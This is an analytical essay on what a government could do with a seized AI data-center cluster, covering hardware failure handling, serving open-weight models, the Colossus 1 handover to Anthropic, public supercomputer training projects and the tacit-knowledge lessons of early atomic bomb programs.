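Large operators have automated much of this work. ByteDance's system kept a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of the time. Software on each server checks the operating system every 2 seconds, the GPUs every 10 and the network every 30. It can therefore detect a crashed network card within 30 seconds, whereas the training software alone would wait about 10 minutes. If it is obvious which machine is faulty, the system replaces it with a standby machine that has already passed its tests. ByteDance keeps four of these spares for a job on 1,024 machines.

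If the cause isn't obvious, the system tries remedies in order. It tests the hardware, then restarts the job, then undoes recent changes to the training code. As a last resort, it reruns a reduced version of the job on overlapping groups of machines to find a machine that computes wrong answers. Wan and colleagues report that, across 19 large jobs, the system resolved 33% of failures by removing a machine after the routine checks, 23% by restarting the job and 9% by undoing code changes. It needed the last resort in about 1% of cases.

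ByteDance's system sometimes removes machines without trying to find the exact fault. When a job hangs, it compares what the program is doing on every machine, picks out the machines that differ from the majority and removes the whole group they belong to. This can remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts the waste because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during a search for the exact fault. Its engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose such a hang by hand.

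Meta's tools look for the first data exchange that stalled, since one blocked exchange soon blocks many others. In a job on 8,000 GPUs that kept restarting, Si and colleagues' Fault Analyzer traced the problem to a single network card. They say engineers working by hand may take hours or days to isolate a faulty machine. Salpekar and colleagues describe a similar tool that analyzes a job on 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

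Even with faster diagnosis, every chip has to wait during the restart, so Salpekar and colleagues also changed the training method. They divide the job into 10 to 20 large groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its own group restarts, and the others continue without it. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which they calculate would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. That figure rests on a single full-scale test because the experiments are so expensive. Lee and colleagues propose having groups duplicate part of one another's work so that training can continue when a chip fails. Their method takes two to three times as much computation, and they have only simulated it at the largest sizes.

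Whoever takes over a cluster would want to keep this software. Much of it runs on the owner's servers and control plane, so officials who wiped the machines to gain access would erase part of it and have to find or build a replacement. Meta has published the code of its communication library, and other public tools exist, but a team still has to fit them to the cluster. Reflection started from public components and built its own repair system. Productive time was 73% for the first 80% of its main training run, and rose to 92% after the engineers adjusted the alerts, the checkpoint schedule and the hardware checks. They needed more than two weeks of running at full size to learn what to fix.

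Unfamiliar hardware takes longer to make reliable. Meta had years of experience with Nvidia's GPUs when it began training on AMD's, but it still met new kinds of memory fault and silent errors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the failure rate has more than halved from its peak as engineers resolved them. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on another new type of accelerator, the longest uninterrupted run of a large job grew from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. A substitute crew might need a similar number of months to make a cluster of Google or Amazon chips reliable, unless the maker helped.

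The hardest faults still need people to diagnose them. A chip that silently computes wrong answers can spoil a training run without crashing it. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, says that confirming the root cause still depends on engineers' expertise. In the developers' early trials, AI agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes.

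AI could reduce a government's dependence on the owner's engineers, though results so far are mixed. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI system for diagnosing broken machines at Google reduced downtime by 18.3% on GPU platforms and 16.1% on TPUs. In *SREGym* (2026), a test of AI agents that diagnose faults in running computer systems, none of nine attempts identified a failing disk. The agents attributed the fault to dropped connections, heavy use or the application. The test dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

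### Why inference is easier to keep running

An inference service usually runs many separate copies of a model, each answering its own requests on a few chips. When a chip fails, software can send new requests to the other copies, though some users have to wait or resend their requests. The failure doesn't force the whole cluster to repeat a step, and the weights don't change, so the service doesn't need to save checkpoints.

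Both kinds of failure occurred within one job at Reflection. After pretraining, the company used about 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning, in which copies of the model attempt tasks and a trainer adjusts the weights according to the results. About 80% of the job's resources went to inference. When a copy failed, the scheduler replaced it while the trainer carried on. When the trainer failed, the whole job had to restart from a checkpoint. Trainer failures made up about 16% of the total, close to the trainer's share of the hardware, so its chips do not seem to have been much less reliable than the rest.

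Inference can continue through many unrepaired failures. Suppose that 100,000 chips serve a model that fits on one eight-chip server, that a chip fails every 30 minutes and disables its server, and that nobody repairs anything for 30 days. The cluster would suffer 1,440 failures and lose about 11% of its capacity. A synchronous training run on the same chips would probably stop within the first hour and not resume.

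A larger model would lose a greater share of its copies, because each copy depends on more chips. If each copy filled a rack of 72 chips, and one failure disabled the whole copy, about 65% of the copies would be down after the same month. A crew could restore most of them by moving each copy onto working chips, which is much simpler than recovering a training run. Some faults, such as a power failure or a bad software update, affect every copy at once. Even Reflection's automated system sometimes needed a person to stop a copy that kept crashing, or to mark a server as faulty so the scheduler would stop using it.

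## What other teams can run on the hardware

A team that wipes a seized cluster erases the owner's scheduler, training code and models along with the passwords. Free software can provide nearly every program a cluster needs, and anyone can download models about as good as the best commercial ones were a few months earlier. The team could probably have a downloaded model answering requests within weeks. Training a new model would take many months, and there is no public substitute for the code and data behind the owner's unfinished training run.

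### Public software

Slurm, a free scheduler that began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs many of the world's scientific supercomputers. A user might ask for 512 servers for two days, and Slurm finds them, starts the program on all of them and returns them to the pool afterward. Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, suits services that should run continuously. An engineer tells it to run 200 copies of a program, and it starts another whenever one fails. Many operators use Slurm for training and Kubernetes for inference, and plenty of engineers outside the AI laboratories know both.

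Training code has to divide one model among thousands of chips. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which is free to download, can do this in several ways at once. It splits each large matrix among the chips in a server, puts successive layers of the model on different servers, and runs many copies of the whole arrangement on different parts of the data. After each step, the copies average their corrections to the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used the same methods on 16,384 GPUs, splitting each matrix 8 ways and the layers 16 ways and running 128 copies. TorchTitan, from the developers of PyTorch, offers similar methods in a simpler program, and Google's MaxText works on TPUs as well as GPUs.

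The code is free, but choosing how to split a model across chips takes experience. If a team divides a matrix across a slow link, every chip waits for that link at every layer, so settings that work well on one cluster can be slow on another.

Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, dominate public inference software. Both process many users' requests together, because a chip must read the model's weights from memory whether it is answering one request or a hundred. vLLM introduced a way of storing each request's working memory in small blocks, which lets long and short requests share a chip with little wasted space. SGLang became known for reusing earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text. Companies such as Fireworks earn money by running open-weight models that they did not train, so a government would find experienced people outside the leading laboratories.

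### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far an open-weight model trails closed models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

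Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap used to be much wider. On a combined score compiled by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

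The average hides differences between tasks. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home, gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But the same report places Kimi 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. In cybersecurity, which a government in an emergency might care about most, open-weight models trail by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

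A US agency might refuse to use a Chinese model for sensitive work, in which case Ergo's six-month gap would apply. A downloaded model also falls further behind over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind when Raschka measured the gap 29 days later. A government can catch up by loading a better open-weight model, but only when a company releases one. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the best existing models is probably larger.

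### Serving a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, so one copy of the weights takes up about 2.8 terabytes. Downloading it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take roughly 40 minutes. The page gives one command to install the program vLLM and another to start the model. On most hardware the second command would fail as written, because no ordinary eight-chip server has enough memory. An engineer has to configure vLLM to spread the model over several servers.

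The model is easy to divide among chips because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its weights sit in separate subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a word or fragment of a word) passes through only a few of them. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the earlier Kimi K3, on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. In the paper, the experts are divided evenly among 8, 16 or 32 chips, so each chip holds 28 experts when there are 32 chips.

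An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of them hold about 2.3 terabytes, which is too little for the weights. Thirty-two hold 4.5 terabytes, enough for the weights and 1.7 terabytes of working memory for users' requests. On 100,000 H200s, a crew could run 100,000 / 32 = 3,125 copies. The table repeats the calculation for other Nvidia chips and for weights compressed to four bits, which halves their size but reduces quality somewhat. It assumes groups of 8, 16, 32 or 64 chips.

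| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips per copy, 8-bit | Copies on 100,000 chips | Chips per copy, 4-bit | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 64 | 1,562 | 32 | 3,125 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 32 | 3,125 | 16 | 6,250 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 16 | 6,250 | 8 | 12,500 |

The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to 问舟. Each parameter needs about two arithmetic operations, so a token takes about 208 billion. An H200 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak. As a rough estimate, an H200 running at 5% of that rate would process about 475 tokens a second, and 100,000 H200s would process about 4 trillion a day.

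Few government uses need that much. If 5,000 officials each used a million tokens a day, which is heavy use, they would need about 120 chips, or four copies of the model. A ministry could rent the sixteen servers this requires far more easily than it could requisition a data center. Serving open-weight models would justify taking a whole cluster only if the government wanted to serve something like millions of heavy users or run a very large number of AI agents at once.

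The four-copy service is also a good starting point for a new crew, because it needs a working network among only a few servers and failures elsewhere in the cluster don't affect it. The crew can add copies as it resets more machines.

### The handover of Colossus 1

Anthropic's move into Colossus 1 is the clearest recent case of one AI laboratory using a cluster built for a rival's models. xAI built the Memphis site to develop Grok. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use the site's entire capacity "within the month". The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs drawing over 300 megawatts. Anthropic planned to use the capacity for Claude's paying subscribers, and it doubled a usage limit on its coding tool the same day.

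The contract allowed slightly longer for the handover. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes capacity "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee", which suggests a handover of up to two months, although a schedule doesn't prove when the last GPU went into service. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, and that Google had arranged to rent another 110,000.

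Building a site takes much longer. HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI’s 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and, once the equipment arrives, another year to get working. Huang praised xAI for needing only 19 days. Converting the Memphis factory took 122 days in all, which was also unusually fast. Anthropic skipped nearly all of this work because the machines were already running when it moved in.

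SpaceX probably still operates the site. Its prospectus calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" for access to computing capacity, and a cloud provider usually maintains the building, power and network and repairs broken hardware, while the customer runs its own programs. If so, Anthropic's engineers would have had to adapt their inference software to the site, but not to learn how to cool it or which servers tended to fail.

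#### Why the site suited inference

Reports differ on why SpaceX gave the site up. The account of slow links and mixed chips comes from *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the newer campuses used Nvidia's Blackwell chips more uniformly.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also attributes the cluster's inefficiency to its mix of chips. It cites an estimate by the brokerage Mirae Asset of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. In synchronous training, the GB200s finish each step first and sit idle until the slower chips finish. Inference avoids this problem because each copy of a model can run on chips of one kind. Copies on GB200s answer faster than copies on H100s, but neither has to wait for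 the other. Distance between campuses also matters little when each copy runs within one building.

Mixing chip types cannot have slowed the site much by itself, however. H100s and H200s calculate at the same speed and differ mainly in memory. If a GB200 is 2.5 times as fast, the site is equivalent to 250,000 H100s when every chip runs at full speed and 220,000 when the GB200s have to wait for the slower chips, a loss of 12%. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI was reportedly getting only 11% of its chips' theoretical output, while Meta and Google typically get 40% or more. A 12% loss would reduce 40% to about 35%, so most of the shortfall must have had other causes.

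Lack of demand may be one explanation. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* says it is unclear how much of the 11% figure reflects idle chips and how much reflects inefficient use, and quotes a PitchBook analyst who thought Grok's user base had never grown large enough to need the site. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported a third explanation from Musk, that training had already moved to Colossus 2. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational cluster of its kind outside Google. It therefore seems to have worked well enough as a single training site, and to have become a problem when SpaceX wanted it to work in sync with its other sites.

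#### What a requisition would lack

SpaceX wanted the deal. It stood to earn nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic brought its own weights, code and engineers, and already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs. The handover is therefore good evidence that a second laboratory can use the machines while the first keeps them running, as jhallard expected, but not that it could use them after the first had left.

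A government could try to copy the arrangement by ordering the owner to keep the site running and give its capacity to another laboratory. The second laboratory would need software for that type of chip. Anthropic, which already uses several types, could use the site more easily than most. The laboratory would also have to trust the owner with its model weights, and it might hesitate to install them on machines run by a resentful competitor.

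Commercial terms can provide similar access. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a July report that SpaceX was in talks to supply the Pentagon with data center capacity for running AI models, in a deal that could be worth billions of dollars. But capacity under contract takes longer to redirect. Anthropic and SpaceX have since amended their contract, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that neither side can give notice before January 2027 or leave before early April. A government that wanted the same GPUs sooner would have to buy out one of the companies or use compulsion.

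### New models on public supercomputers

Teams in two European projects trained AI models on supercomputers they hadn't built. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained BLOOM on France's Jean Zay in 2022. A Swiss group from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing center trained Apertus on the center's Alps machine in 2025. Both teams adapted Megatron-LM and used Slurm. Mozilla cites the Swiss project as an example of complete openness because the group released the weights, data and training code.

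The computation figures in the table use a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| | BLOOM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 Nvidia A100s | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion (largest version) |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
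| Training time | About 3.5 months | About 3 months for a repeat, by its developers' estimate |
| Computation | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A large company's model | Google's PaLM (2022), 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Meta's Llama 3 405B (2024), 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

BLOOM's developers lost one or two GPUs a week, kept four spare servers and saved a checkpoint every three hours. A software fault and a shortage of disk space each stopped the run for several hours. These problems were manageable on 384 GPUs. The Swiss team that trained Apertus had to fix storage bottlenecks and an unstable network before jobs on thousands of GPUs ran reliably. The Apertus technical report lists about a hundred authors, although many of them worked on data and testing rather than on the machine.

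Neither model was near the frontier. BLOOM roughly matched the original GPT-3, then two years old, and trailed the better English-language models of its own year. Apertus did well against other models whose developers had published their data, but it was far behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out a month earlier. Both teams used only about a sixth as much computation as the company models in the table, and a seized cluster would remove that limit. Ninety days on 4,096 chips is 8.8 million chip-hours, which 100,000 chips could provide in less than four days if the work scaled perfectly.

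The teams needed more than chips, though. BigScience began in May 2021 and didn't start its main training run until March 2022. The Swiss AI Initiative launched in December 2023, about 21 months before it released Apertus. The teams spent most of that time on people, data, software and small experiments. A new team could reuse some of the results, but more chips would not have shortened all of that work.

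Both teams also had the full support of the people who ran the supercomputer, and BigScience had help from engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and the Jean Zay center. So these projects are evidence that a public team can train a large model with the operator's cooperation. A government that had lost the operator would first have to rebuild the site's software.

### Which tasks are feasible, and how soon

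The table lists tasks from easiest to hardest, with the estimated time to a first useful result for each. The estimates assume an undamaged site, chip makers willing to help and an outside crew of a few dozen competent people. The third column assumes the operator's staff stay and help, and the fourth assumes they have left and the crew wipes the machines. The estimates are based on server reset times, the Colossus handover and the two European projects, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

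| Task | What it needs besides the machines | Estimate with the operator's staff | Estimate from wiped machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the cluster off | Control of the power supply | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Serving an open-weight model | Public weights and inference software | 1–3 days | 2–4 weeks |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Training code and suitable examples | 1–3 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
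| Scientific simulation | Existing programs that suit the chips | 1–3 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Running a rival laboratory's model | The rival's consent, weights, code and engineers | 2–8 weeks | 2–4 months |
| Pretraining a model like Apertus | Training code, trillions of tokens and specialists | 4–6 months | 6–9 months |
| Continuing the owner's training run | The tenant's code, data, checkpoint and keys, and probably its staff | Hours to days, if the tenant helps too | Possibly never |

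#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. A government might use it to teach a model its own procedures or to stop it from refusing certain requests. Adjusting every weight commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the training program also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 45 terabytes, which would require at least 560 H100s and perhaps 1,000 in practice. At the failure rate Meta had when training Llama 3, a job on 1,000 GPUs would fail about every two days, so even a team that took several hours to recover each time could finish the job.

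A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is one of the model's matrices, and *B* and *A* are two much thinner ones. Kimi K3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, according to *GC-MoE K3*, and a 7,168 by 7,168 matrix contains 51.4 million weights. If *B* is 7,168 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 7,168, the crew has to train only 229,376 numbers, less than 0.5% as many. The job then needs little more memory than serving the model does. This kind of fine-tuning can change a model's habits and add some specialized knowledge, but it is unlikely to make up six months of general progress.

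#### Scientific simulation

Governments already have software that simulates weather, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and staff who run it on GPU supercomputers. xAI's announcement of the Anthropic deal, reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*, lists this sort of high-performance computing among the uses of Colossus 1. Whether a cluster suits this work depends largely on the age of its chips.

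Many simulations need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. With fewer digits, small rounding errors can accumulate over millions of steps and spoil the result. AI models can work with much less precision, often 8 bits or even 4 per number, and chip makers have given more of each chip to this low-precision arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 34 trillion ordinary double-precision operations a second. The newer B300 is far faster for AI but can perform only slightly more than 1 trillion.

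In theory, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.4 × 10¹⁸ double-precision operations a second, more than the peak of about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ for El Capitan, the supercomputer the United States uses for nuclear weapons research. The same number of newer B300s could perform only about 0.12 × 10¹⁸. A government that wanted to run simulations might therefore do better to seize an older cluster. Google's TPUs have no double-precision hardware, and teams would also have to rewrite most of their programs to use them.

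Programmers can partly compensate for the hardware's low precision by combining several low-precision operations into one precise operation. This works best for large matrix multiplications, which are a minor part of many simulations. Some simulations can safely do part of their work at lower precision, but scientists have to check each program individually.

#### Pretraining and the owner's unfinished run

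A team that pretrains a new model needs data that open-weight releases usually leave out. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied all the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the nonprofit Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project among the projects that release training data and code as well as weights. A government could start from one of these and add its own records.

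With a public recipe, 4,096 good chips and a crew that could keep them running, pretraining a model in about three months seems realistic. The estimates in the table add time for preparing the software and for the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The result would probably be worse than an open-weight model the government could have downloaded on the first day. Pretraining makes sense mainly if the government needs to know exactly what went into the model, or distrusts every available model. Matching the best commercial models would require an experienced laboratory's data and methods, and anyone who had to assemble those would probably need more than a year.

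The tenant's unfinished training run might be the most valuable thing on the cluster. To resume it, a team needs the tenant's code, data and latest checkpoint, plus a record of which data the model has already seen. The checkpoint includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the model's weights, and it may be split among files in a way that only the tenant's code can read. If the tenant's engineers cooperate, they can restart the run as they would after any failure. Officials cannot recover it without either the engineers' help or the decryption keys.

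In an intermediate case, officials obtain a readable checkpoint and the inference code but cannot continue the training. They could still run the partly trained model and fine-tune it with public tools, though it would lack the tenant's later training in following instructions and using tools. It could still be better than any open-weight model if the run was nearly complete, but Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo would almost certainly be more useful if the run was only a few weeks old.

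## How much depends on the engineers themselves

The estimates for wiped machines assumed an outside crew of a few dozen competent people. Whether a government can find them depends on the work it wants done. It could hire technicians to replace failed chips fairly easily, but researchers who know what data to train a leading model on are very hard to recruit.

### Four kinds of expertise

Site staff look after the power, cooling and hardware. Thousands of data centers employ electricians, cooling engineers and hardware technicians, and much of what they need to know about a new site is in wiring diagrams, maintenance schedules and suppliers' manuals. Repairs don't take many people. At one failure every 30 minutes, a 100,000-chip cluster has 48 failures a day. If each needed two hours of a technician's time, repairs would take 96 hours of work a day, or about 17 technicians working eight-hour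 shifts five days a week. Power, cooling and security require additional staff, but contractors could probably supply most of the people needed within weeks.

Cluster staff run the network, storage and scheduler, and restart failed jobs. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people, so five posts would take 21 people. Supercomputing centers and cloud companies employ many engineers who could do this work on a thousand chips. Far fewer have worked on a single job that uses tens of thousands of chips, a scale at which some faults first appear. Suppliers can provide some of the missing expertise, as they did on the Korean cluster that trained Solar Open, and written procedures help with faults that have happened before.

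The people who write distributed training code, which splits one model across many chips, are even scarcer. Most of them work for AI developers or chip makers. A new team that wants to train a conventional model on Nvidia GPUs can avoid writing most of this code by using Megatron-LM or similar free programs. A team that wants to train an unusual model or use Amazon's chips has to write much more of it.

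Researchers who choose the data and training methods are the hardest to replace. They decide how much computer code to mix with ordinary text and how quickly to adjust the weights at each stage, and they judge which results from a small model will still hold for one a hundred times larger. Some of these answers appear in technical reports, but the leading laboratories keep their best current ones secret. Malik (2023) put the going rate for an AI researcher at about $5 million in cash and stock, and jhallard's example of Meta suggests that even much larger offers don't quickly put a company among the leading laboratories.

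A government that only wants to serve an open-weight model needs site and cluster staff and a few engineers who know vLLM or SGLang, but not these researchers. Pretraining a modest model also requires people who understand training code, and matching the best commercial models requires all four groups.

### Copying the atomic bomb from documents

jhallard's argument that nobody can seize a laboratory's tacit knowledge has a precedent in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of what people need to know to design an atomic bomb, which MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted. They argue that people pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working together, because it may be impossible to put fully into words. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not write instructions that would let someone else do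 it.

The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory expected bomb design to be easy once they had the nuclear material. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the laboratory opened, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, setting off many detonators at almost the same instant, and learning to shape plutonium, a metal nobody had worked with before.

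Later programs knew that a bomb was possible, and some had detailed information about the American one. None of the five programs in the table was faster than the American program.

| Program | Start | First test | Help from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb |
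| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | A few scientists with wartime experience of producing nuclear material, but not of bomb design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded but legible notes |

The Soviet diagram came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat the same calculations and tests.

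Britain had people as well as documents, but the people hadn't worked on every part of the bomb. They knew what the explosive lenses (shaped blocks that focus the blast inward) should look like, but the explosive shrank unevenly when they cast it, and they had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 British officials planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of whom worked on weapons.

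MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but said they still relied on judgment to know when the programs were wrong. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a textbook containing everything a designer knows but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

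Inherited software can also make people overconfident. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and some senior designers left. Their younger colleagues came to trust the computer programs' predictions more than they had. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected their weapons. A crew that inherits a tenant's training code could make a similar mistake, because the code can run without errors and still produce a poor model.

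The study has weaknesses, several of which it acknowledges. Many of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. More importantly for computing, the dates in the table include the time each country took to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. A government that seizes a cluster is more like a bomb program that has its plutonium from the start, so the closer comparison is how long the design work would have taken alone, which nobody knows.

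A well-known counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the laboratory chose three recent PhDs because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The three produced a credible design, but they didn't have to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British teams had their greatest difficulties with manufacturing.

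### How software differs

A program can be copied exactly, with no manufacturing step to introduce variation. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical bomb, because materials varied and production workers filled gaps in the instructions in their own ways. If officials obtain a tenant's complete code, with the right versions of the libraries it depends on, it will work on the same machines as before. The code also contains much of what the engineers learned by trial and error, including the settings they found to work and the fixes for old faults, so it gives officials considerably more than Fuchs gave the Soviet Union.

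The code doesn't usually include the reasons for its settings, though. A setting may be there because it prevents a rare crash, or because somebody once tried it and never changed it back. Some knowledge is never written into the code. The Korean operators who gave suspect servers small jobs to keep them out of the main run had left a trace in the scheduler, but a newcomer would have needed to ask someone what it meant.

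Software teams can also learn faster than bomb designers could. An engineer can start a small training job, see it fail within minutes and try again dozens of times in a day. A team can therefore rebuild lost know-how in weeks or months, at least for problems that appear on a few servers. Problems that appear only at full scale are more like nuclear testing, because each attempt is expensive and teams can make only a few. Meta simulated a huge cluster on ordinary processors partly to get around these limits.

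AI engineers also publish much more than weapons designers did, and they change employers often. A Nature editorial (2014) reported an argument that tacit knowledge in biology has been spreading as communications technology makes it easier to share and write down. Knowledge of how to engineer large training runs has clearly spread in a similar way. Meta and ByteDance have described how they handle failures, and projects such as OLMo release complete training code. Laboratories share less about how they choose data and methods, because their advantage over rivals depends on those choices. The tacit knowledge argument is therefore convincing for building a leading model but fairly weak for running a published one.

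### Why repeating a result takes fewer people

OpenAI has given some evidence on how many people it takes to build a new model and to retrain an old one. In April 2025 it released a conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had built GPT-4.5, then its largest model. They said the model had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort, according to notes on the recording in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. The project began about two years before the conversation, and planning and trial runs took roughly a year before the main training run. Yet the team thought a handful of people could now retrain GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023.

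The difference arises partly because a team training a new model faces questions that nobody has answered. If there are 50 such questions, and two people need a month to test each one on small models, the tests take 100 person-months before the main run begins, and some of the answers will be wrong at full size. A team repeating an old model already has the settings and can skip these tests.

A larger run may also need new software. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters and change how it managed the run's state. Once the new software worked, training an older, smaller model with it was easy.

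Newer chips also help. An H100 does about three times as much training arithmetic per second as its predecessor, Nvidia's A100, so a team using H100s needs about a third as many chips to repeat an A100 run in the same time. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, the team also has about a third as many interruptions.

Even knowing that something is possible saves work. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the Soviet team could safely concentrate on plutonium at first, because the Americans had shown that a plutonium bomb worked. The Americans had pursued plutonium and uranium at the same time in case one failed.

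The GPT-4.5 team described using judgment much as the weapons designers did. The measurements from a training run are noisy, and deciding whether the run was healthy was sometimes like "reading tea leaves". But their experience could also mislead them. When the run had several faults with apparently unrelated symptoms, the engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the real one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple PyTorch addition function, and most users never triggered it. Someone found it by reading through the code, and fixing it cleared up all the symptoms. A good outside engineer could have done the same, but might have taken longer to notice that anything was wrong.

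The handful of people at OpenAI would have had its code, data and clusters, and could have asked the colleagues who built them. A government team would be repeating a known result without any of this. The Apertus project, which used public code and listed about a hundred authors, is probably a better guide to how many people a government would need for pretraining.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

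In November 2023, it briefly looked as though Microsoft might have to continue OpenAI's work either without OpenAI's staff or with them as its own employees. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in it. On November 17, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The news blindsided Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.

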